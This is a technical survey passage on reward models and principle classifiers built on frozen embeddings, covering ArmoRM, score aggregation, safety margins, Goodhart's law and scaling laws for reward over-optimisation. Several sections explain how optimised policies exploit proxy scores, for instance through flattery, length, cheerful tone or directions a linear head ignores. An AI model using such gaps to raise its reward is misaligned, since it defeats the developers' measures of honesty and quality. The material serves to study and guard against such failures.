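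Frozen embeddings also make testing faster. Sun and colleagues' test data contain 500 replies to each of 2,000 prompts, for three models and two tasks. Scoring these 6 million replies with a 2-billion-parameter reward model can take more than 100 hours on the GPUs they used, and each new reward model has to score them all again. Embeddings only have to be computed once, and a new head can then usually score one model's test replies on one task within a minute.

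As a demonstration, the team repeated earlier research on ensembles, which average several reward models to curb over-optimisation. They trained and tested 12,000 models on a single server without graphics cards. The 6,000 LightGBM models took 4.9 hours and the 6,000 neural networks took 17.3 hours. Averaging ten heads improved the results significantly, though the benefit shrank when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. Averaging cannot help much when the encoder maps an honest and a misleading reply to nearly the same vector, because all ten heads will then give them nearly the same score.

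Sun and colleagues concede that the advantages of frozen embeddings may not last, since deep learning has mostly succeeded by training whole networks end to end, and computation keeps getting cheaper.

### Turning several scores into one

A developer with a score for each principle still needs a single number to rank replies by. The simplest choice is a weighted sum, with the offsetting already seen in the bench saw example. Suppose a user asks for a job application letter. One draft is persuasive and gives the user a degree that they never mentioned. The other is accurate and a bit dull. Let the scores run from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on honesty:

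| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with the invented degree | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.725 | 0.20 |
| Accurate letter | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The first letter, with the invented degree, gets the higher weighted sum. At these weights, an extra 0.043 of helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.1 in honesty, and the first letter's lead in helpfulness is more than enough to offset its lower honesty score. Any honesty weight above one third reverses the choice, but a letter with a smaller lie could still score higher than an honest one.

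The minimum takes the lowest of the scores, so no amount of helpfulness can raise the first letter above 0.20. But it ignores the other scores, so a letter with 0.60 for both helpfulness and honesty ties with the accurate letter even though it is much less honest.

The minimum is also sensitive to individual classifiers' errors. If each of 19 classifiers wrongly gives a very low score to 2% of acceptable replies, and their errors are independent, then 32% of acceptable replies get at least one such score and therefore a very low reward. A weighted sum would dilute each error with the other classifiers' scores.

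Taking the minimum is also sensitive to where each score's zero is. Adding a constant to every honesty score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks replies, but it can change how a minimum ranks them, because it can change which score is lowest. Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant undetermined, so scores trained on pairs need a common zero before taking their minimum makes sense.

Both rules need scores in comparable units. *reward-lens* (2026) found that the typical gap between a better and a worse reply was 4 to 10 units in one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 in another. In an unweighted sum of those two scores, the second would have little effect.

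### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights also cannot adapt to the prompt. Safety should count for a lot when the prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for little when the user wants help with a maths problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that computes the weights from the prompt.

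Its embedding is the last-layer activation of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt and reply. A linear layer turns this vector into 19 scores, including honesty, truthfulness, safety, code style and verbosity. The language model stayed frozen, so the team could save the vectors and fit the linear layer with ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

For this step they used absolute ratings instead of preference pairs. Suppose raters give two replies 1 and 5 points, and two others 2 and 3. Converting both cases to pairs gives the same label, "the second is better", and loses the size of the gap. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, which they converted to run from 0 to 1. No dataset covered all 19 objectives, so the loss for each text included only the objectives on which that text was rated. They kept objectives with similar names separate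 because the raters differed. For example, human annotators in the United States rated one dataset, and GPT-4 rated another using different instructions.

A second small network, the gate, takes only the prompt's embedding and returns 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the objectives. The gate was trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while everything else stayed fixed.

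Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity. Since the weights can't be negative, no choice of weights would have cancelled that tendency. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no overall correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, but a bias towards length could remain for particular kinds of prompt or reply.

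The test was RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which one reply counts as the better one. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its frozen embedding, and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's advantage over its own starting model was uneven:

| | Starting model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
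| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets | 74.9 | 74.3 |

These were strong results in 2024 for two small additions to a frozen network. They don't show that the separate objectives caused the improvement, because ArmoRM also learned from the rating and preference data used to train the additions. A single new head trained on the same data would have been a fairer comparison.

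ArmoRM's weights are easier to inspect than a single opaque score, but the gate was trained to predict people's overall choices, so its weights may differ from those a written principle would call for. The gate's only input is the prompt, so it may give safety a low weight for an innocent question even when the reply is harmful. The final score for each prompt is also still a weighted sum, so high scores on other attributes could outweigh the invented degree.

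Other researchers have used the 19 scores without the gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for instance, combines pairs of them, such as honesty and verbosity, in a weighted sum.

### Reshaping the embedding with preferences

ArmoRM's frozen network had already been trained on preference pairs, so its embedding wasn't that of an ordinary language model. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) change the embedding more deliberately in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. They train the encoder together with the head instead of freezing it, and add a contrastive loss to the Bradley–Terry loss.

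The contrastive loss uses activations from the middle of replies. For each preference pair, it increases the cosine similarity between the activations at two tokens of the preferred reply. It also decreases the similarity between the activations at one token of the preferred reply and one token of the rejected reply. The later token acts as a "goal state", so activations early in a reply should come to resemble those that good replies reach later. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the network can't separate them by topic.

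Nath and colleagues first tested this on mathematics, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution and a language model with 7 billion parameters. Adding their loss to the Bradley–Terry loss raised the AUROC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by about 0.05 on the GSM8k benchmark and 0.09 on MATH, which is harder. The average gain was 0.04 on five other sets of maths problems not used in training. The new reward model also mostly did better than the one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone when both were given only the beginning of a solution.

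The gain on broader preferences was smaller. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. A goal state has a clear meaning in maths, where solutions are right or wrong. Judgements of helpfulness are noisier, and a reply can be good in many ways.

The new embedding also provides a second score, which measures how similar a new text's final activations are to the average for all preferred replies in the training data. The team applied this score to 50 pre-generated solutions per problem and discarded any with a negative similarity. On MATH, the share of correct solutions rose from 40.2% to 52.0%, but the rule discarded 65.6% of all solutions. By a rough calculation, only about 18 of every 40 correct solutions survived. That loss is acceptable when 50 attempts are available and a majority vote decides,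 as in this test, but not for a filter that sees only one reply per user.

### A direction that annotates safety margins

An embedding can improve a reward model without being its input. A preference pair records which reply is safer but not by how much, and asking people to rate the difference in safety is expensive. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that difference from a direction in embedding space.

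To find the safety direction **s**, the team used a language model that follows instructions but has no safeguards to write a harmful answer to each of a set of harmful questions. They paired each harmful answer with a harmless one from a template such as "I cannot answer that". They then subtracted the embedding of each harmful answer from that of its harmless counterpart, averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one.

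For a pair in an existing preference dataset, the raw margin is s·(e⁺ − e⁻), the distance between the two replies along this direction. The team sorted the raw margins into ten bins of equal size and gave them the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The margin m then enters the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)

Suppose the preferred reply already scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Since 0.69 is also the ordinary loss for a tie, training with the margin keeps pushing the two scores apart as if they were equal. It pushes less on pairs with a small margin.

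Feng and colleagues trained four ordinary reward models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on data with and without these margins. The margins raised accuracy at picking the harmless reply by an average of 2.05 percentage points on one dataset and 2.34 on another. Margins from an ensemble of three reward models gave similar gains (1.89 and 2.62 points) but took 72 to 276 minutes to compute, compared with 21 to 23 minutes for LEGEND.

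The gains for individual models ranged from 0.17 to 5.39 points. With 662 test pairs in one dataset and 1,000 in the other, each accuracy has a standard error of more than a point, so the average is more reliable than any single result. The smallest model's accuracy on the second dataset started at 53.56%, hardly better than guessing, and rose only to 53.73% with the margins.

LEGEND also depends heavily on the model that supplies the direction. When a 13-billion-parameter annotator replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, two of the four reward models on the second dataset did worse than with no margins. The larger annotator's margins were closer together, which suggests that it separated harmless from harmful replies less clearly. Since every harmless example was a stock refusal, the direction may also partly measure how much a reply sounds like a refusal. A reply that answers a sensitive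 question safely and in full could then get too small a margin.

### What else raises the score

Tone and style can also raise a reply's score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) measured this effect in a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The model is a fully trained 435-million-parameter language model with a linear head, so its encoder isn't frozen. But ArmoRM's link between quality scores and verbosity shows that a linear layer on a frozen embedding can have the same kind of problem.

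Revel and colleagues took 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. The target features were helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then used a regression to estimate how many points of reward go with each feature when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

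They compared the reward model with an earlier version that had not yet trained on these pairs. The training had much of its intended effect. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, on a scale that runs from about −8.5 to 6.2 in the later version, and eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. An eloquent reply still scored higher than an equally helpful and harmless one in plainer words.

The later version agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. It scored the rejected reply higher on the remaining 26%, even though it had been trained on this dataset. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human choice and further training reversed its choice.

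Unreliable labels may explain some of this disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in the target features for 73% of pairs, and when the team read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the replies apart either. When GPT-4 Turbo did prefer one reply, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. People may have mislabelled many of the pairs in the second group, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may apply similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness that differ from the raters'. These data can't separate the two explanations, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to assess another risks circularity.

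A rewriting test avoids part of that problem. Another language model changed the style of a random 1% of the pairs while trying to keep the meaning, and the team analysed the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed. The reward model's agreement with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of the reward model switching to the rejected reply rose by 13% when the preferred reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. These effects are small, but the rewording was mild and hadn't been optimised to cause errors.

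### Several preferences in one embedding

A combined reward can only balance preferences that its embedding represents. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model's embedding represents six preferences: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team freezes a finished reward model, takes its last-token embedding, and trains a separate linear classifier for each preference. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per preference, and the hard version adds a middle label, such as "minorly harmful".

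GPM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the best average on the easy version, at 79.6%. A baseline built on a similar language model reached 75.2%. On the hard version, GPM's average dropped to 67.0%. No reward model ranked high on all six preferences. In the easy version, GPM got 90.9% on harmlessness but only 72.6% on correctness and 71.1% on helpfulness. Wang, Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may neglect some preferences, or that current training methods may be bad at balancing them.

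Some of the higher accuracies are probably less meaningful than they seem. On complexity, five reward models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters all got exactly 90.9%. That would happen if 90.9% of the test texts had the same label and the classifiers gave that label to every text. Two of these five also tied on correctness at 74.5%, above GPM's 72.6%. If 74.5% is likewise the share of the most common correctness label, GPM's classifier did no better than giving every text that label. This would strengthen the paper's conclusion that these embeddings represent preferences unevenly, but it would also mean that the averages overstate how well the classifiers perform.

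A probe of this kind shows what information the embedding contains, but the reward head may not use all of it. An embedding may represent correctness well while the head gives it almost no weight. For this reason Wang, Huo and colleagues add a method that looks at individual predictions. They group labelled validation texts by preference and label, and compute the centre of each group in embedding space. For a new prompt and reply, they measure the distance from its embedding **h** to each centre **c**:

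d = ‖h − c‖

They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the reward for a text depends mainly on harmlessness. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb was close to those centres. If a text is far from every centre, the reward model may be relying on something that none of the six preferences covers, so a developer has reason to distrust the score. They propose accepting a reward only if the nearest centre is within a set distance.

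The check needs no retraining and works with any reward model whose activations are available. But distance measures how familiar a text looks, not whether its score is right. The groups include harmful and incorrect texts as well as good ones, so a bad reply can be close to a centre and pass. The rule would flag a strange text with an inflated score, but it would miss a fluent, ordinary-looking reply that the reward model scores too highly because of its cheerful tone.

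## Why a score stops tracking the value it measures when it is optimised

Selection and training tend to favour overrated replies. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with that wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

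### Four ways for a score to fail

The law covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

Regressional Goodhart affects any inexact measure, because part of the score is noise. Some of the replies with the highest honesty scores are very honest, and others happen to resemble the honest training examples. Choosing the highest-scoring replies selects both kinds, so the chosen replies are less honest on average than their scores suggest.

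Extremal Goodhart happens when selection leads to replies unlike those the developer used to check the score. Among ordinary replies, those with a caveat or two may well be more honest than those with none, so a linear classifier may add a little to the honesty score for each caveat. It then gives a very high score to a reply so heavily hedged that the user learns nothing from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

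In causal Goodhart, the score and the value are correlated only because something else causes both. Careful writers tend to be honest and to cite sources, so citations in human text are a sign of honesty. A policy trained on a score that rewards citations can add them without becoming more careful, and it may invent some.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the developer's. For example, if a company knows that a developer filters training documents with an honesty classifier, it can write its advertising in the sober style that scores well.

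*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The simplest mathematical example gives this objection some support, because selecting for a higher score there still tends to yield higher value.

### Value plus independent error

Let V be the true value of a reply and X the classifier's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose that V and X are independent standard normal variables. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Its correlation with the value is 0.71, and it ranks a random pair of replies correctly 75% of the time. This is close to the 74% agreement with human choices that Revel and colleagues found for their reward model.

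Now draw 16 replies and keep the one with the highest score. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average highest value among n standard normal draws:

(0.2069 · log(log n) + 0.942)⁴

The highest of n = 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The score's standard deviation is 1.41, so the highest score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. The value V and the error X have the same distribution, so for a given total, each averages half of it. The highest-scoring reply therefore averages about 1.25 in value and 1.25 in error.

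If the value V and the error X have different variances, the value's share of the winning score is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the error's standard deviation is twice the value's, that share is one fifth.

So best-of-16 improves the true value, but by only half as much as it raises the score. Choosing by true value would have gained 1.77. The selected reply outscores a fresh draw 94% of the time but is truly better only about 83% of the time. The score also tracks the value less closely among high-scoring replies, with a correlation of only 0.36 in the top sixteenth.

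A developer who knows the two variances can correct the prediction by halving every score, but this doesn't improve the choice because the ranking stays the same.

### Rare errors and heavy tails

The normal distribution makes very large errors almost impossible, and that assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that the classifier has one additional fault. For one reply in a thousand, chosen independently of its value, the score is 20 points too high. The accuracy on random pairs hardly changes, but best-of-n behaves very differently:

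| Draws | Average winning score without the fault | Average value without the fault | Average value with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 3,000 | 5.02 | 2.51 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

A faulty reply is seldom among 16 draws, but 3,000 draws usually include several, and one of them gets the highest score whatever its value. With still more draws, the value of the selected reply recovers, but only because every faulty reply gets the same bonus of 20. Once there are hundreds of faulty replies, the ordinary part of the score determines which one is selected, so selection starts to favour higher-value replies again.

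If the bonuses varied widely in size, more draws would keep producing larger ones. An error behaves like this when its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. A power law such as x⁻³ is heavy-tailed, but the normal distribution isn't.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of replies scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, even though their scores keep rising. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the value has no upper limit, the average value rises without limit. A developer shouldn't rely too much on this second result, because the fault in the table is independent and light-tailed, and the value is still lower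 at 3,000 draws than at 100.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between score and value. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

### How far selection moves the model

Researchers usually compare selection with training by the KL divergence that each produces, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural.

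For best-of-n, rank all the replies that the model might write by score, and let u be the share that scores below a given reply. In a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n makes a reply at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the n draws could be the winner. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning replies:

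KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. A thousand draws give 5.91, so the divergence grows slowly with n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In the bench saw example, where the model is equally likely to write either of two replies, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many replies the system draws. The formula is accurate when each reply is so unlikely that the n draws seldom contain duplicates, which is usually true of long replies but not of yes-or-no answers.

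The average score can change a lot even when the divergence is small. If the chance of an error above x is x⁻³, an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion replies. A policy that produces such an error once in a thousand replies, and otherwise writes as before, raises its average score by about 15. Its divergence is only about 0.02 nats. If the score were standard normal, the same rise would require at least 112 nats. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Almost all its replies are unchanged, so their average value needn't improve.

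They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 replies from a chat model, but its results on random token sequences were ambiguous. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal on 30,000 random sequences. An automated search found high-scoring sequences, but a policy would need a large divergence to write any of them often. Writing the best one 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the policy's average reward by less than 0.03.

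This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. But the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tail of the whole score is only indirect evidence about the tail of its error.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, strong enough optimisation should keep increasing the value, but an influential experiment found that it didn't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair was always labelled as the preferred one.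 They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised replies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d = √KL, with two constants α and β fitted separately for each method. The peaks follow by setting the derivative to zero:

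| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score gained | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α² / 4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at d = | α / β | exp(α/β) |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5. That corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, and they concede that it probably doesn't hold near that point.

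Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't change the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially. The 2,000 figure isn't a minimum for a small head on a frozen embedding, because Gao and colleagues trained whole language models.

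A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better replies, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A developer therefore can't use the divergence at which best-of-n peaks as a stopping point for reinforcement learning.

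### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. They connect β with this effect and α with regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is a reason to collect fresh labels as the policy changes. They calculate that spreading the same distance d over k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β·d·log k to the final gold score. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round.

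Kwa and colleagues reach a similar explanation mathematically. Light-tailed errors that are independent of value shouldn't cause a lasting fall in value. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that error and value are dependent. The features that earn a reply an undeserved high score may also make it worse, as needless length does.

Dependence between the error and the value can limit the gain even if the score is right on average at every level of value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the value is standard normal. Replies with values between −1 and 1 get scores with a large normal error, and all others get exact scores. The very highest scores then nearly always go to replies in that range with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of the top-scoring replies tends to 0. The limit is 1, because a reply with a value near 1 needs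 a smaller error to reach a given score than one with a lower value. The gain is still limited, since 16 draws with independent errors already gained 1.25.

The gold-model design measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but misses any way in which the gold model departs from what people want. In one of the paper's examples, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which is a hole rather than something full of holes, yet the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge.

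The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so their errors may be correlated. For example, if both overrate confident replies, the gold curve will rise as the policy becomes more confident. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Direct preference methods

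Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the policy no external score to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents over-optimisation. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting model. GPT-4 judged whether the summaries were better than those in the dataset.

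The win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under weak constraints, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula d(α − β log d) also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any particular formula.

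A DPO-trained policy implies a reward, which is high for replies that training has made more likely. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward was higher for the preferred reply in a pair. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries the models wrote, so it would have been little help in choosing the checkpoint that wrote best.

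One explanation is that different policies can minimise DPO's loss on the same data. The loss depends only on the replies in the dataset, which are a tiny share of all possible replies. Suppose there are three possible replies, and one label prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. The loss is minimised by a policy that writes each of these two replies half the time, but also by one that always writes the third, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

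### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model replies as items with independent, normally distributed true rewards, whose standard deviation is σ. A prompt makes each item a suitable answer with probability p. The developer has M pairwise comparisons and can move the policy by at most K nats. They prove that the average gain in true reward then obeys

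gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound comes from two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-16 this is 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ gained by choosing on true value. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different items, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the labels carry no information about the rest. The best of 2pM normal draws averages no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The paper also constructs a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve the bound up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

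On this account, further optimisation gains nothing once K reaches about log(pM). The theorem gives an upper bound that levels off, but it doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. It also assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third. An embedding classifier relies on the opposite assumption, that a label on one text gives information about texts with similar embeddings. The factor p is only a rough allowance for this, so a developer can't use the formula to calculate a safe K for a particular classifier.

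The experiments test how the peak gain depends on M. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on them. The team then selected from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. With clean labels, √log M accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. With noisy labels it accounted for 94.7% to 96.3%, which is below the overall range of 97% to 99% stated in the paper's abstract. Plain log M fitted almost as well in most cases, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √log M in particular.

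Extra labels have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. The number of prompts also grew, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the trend may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policies, so the evidence for the formula comes from selecting and reweighting existing replies.

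### What a linear reward cannot distinguish

With a linear head, the error has a geometric structure, although the theory so far treats it as random. The total w·e + b depends only on how far the embedding **e** extends along the direction of **w**. For the honesty classifier in the bench saw example, w = (2, 1, −0.5) and b = −1. Reply A, with embedding (1, 2, 0), has a total of 3. A text with embedding (0, 0, −8) also has a total of 3 and gets the same reward of 0.95, though its embedding is at right angles to A's.

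More generally, adding any vector **v** with w·v = 0 to an embedding leaves the reward unchanged. In an embedding with 768 numbers, 767 independent directions have this property. If texts become less truthful along one of them, the policy can shift its outputs in that direction without losing reward. The KL penalty is then the only part of the training objective that could discourage this shift.

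The labels may not determine all of **w** either. The smallest dataset in Sun and colleagues' tests had 500 preference pairs, and each embedding had 2,048 numbers. With these sizes, there are at least 1,548 independent directions along which the two replies in every pair have the same value. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights leaves the weights along these directions at zero, so the score ignores any differences along them in new texts, even if people would care about those differences a great deal. This resembles the gap that Rafailov and colleagues describe in DPO. Once its weights are set, a linear head gives every unseen text a definite score, but that score can still be wrong.

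A separate problem is that the highest rewards probably lie far from the training examples. A linear total rises without limit in the direction of **w**. If the encoder scales all its embeddings to length one, the maximum lies where **e** points exactly along **w**. In 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with **w**. Real texts aren't random, and fitting to labels gives **w** some relation to them, but logistic regression doesn't require any example to lie near the maximum. It places a boundary between the two classes, and its predicted probabilities become more extreme with distance from that boundary, even where there are no labelled examples.

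Whether a policy can exploit this depends on whether the encoder maps any readable text to such an embedding. The distance check that Wang, Huo and colleagues proposed uses every direction of the embedding, so it could catch some movement that doesn't affect the reward.

### When a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty works best against replies that the starting model rarely writes and whose reward is bounded. The optimal policy weights each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a classifier's probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so no reply can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a reply that the starting model writes once in a billion times would still appear less than once in 45,000. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 10⁴³, so the bound gives no protection.

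Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward to avoid catastrophic Goodhart. They warn that bounding has a drawback when large differences in the true reward matter, as in stock trading. A principle classifier's sigmoid gives very good and excellent replies nearly the same score, so the policy gains little reward from moving from very good to excellent.

The penalty is much weaker against errors that the starting model already makes often, because it measures distance from that model. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's replies flatter the user, and that the classifier scores them 0.3 higher than the others. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters in 69% of its replies. A policy that always flattered would have a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that always gave an unusually careful kind of reply, which the starting model gives once in a million times,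 would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs. With a larger penalty, the policy settled closer to its starting point. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so the gap between the two scores widened. The penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy to decide when to stop. Experiments described later measure the effect of a KL penalty when the reward comes from a probe.

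## Experiments with filters on generated text and on training data

Developers can use a classifier to filter a language model's text as it is generated, its finished replies, or its training documents. None of these uses trains the model to raise the classifier's score, so filtering experiments show how well the classifier's accuracy holds up before such training puts more pressure on it.

### Filtering GPT-2 one token at a time

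Schramowski and colleagues built an early filter of this kind from the moral direction that they had found in BERT's embeddings. They applied it to GPT-2, an older language model that often produced insults. GPT-2 writes the text and BERT supplies the scores, so the filter needs no access to GPT-2's activations. For every new token, the system goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of them whose probabilities add up to at least p.
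2. The filter adds each remaining candidate to the whole text so far, embeds the result with BERT and computes its moral score.
3. It removes candidates that score below a threshold t, but always keeps at least five, using the scores to rank them if too few pass.
4. GPT-2 samples the next token from the candidates that remain.

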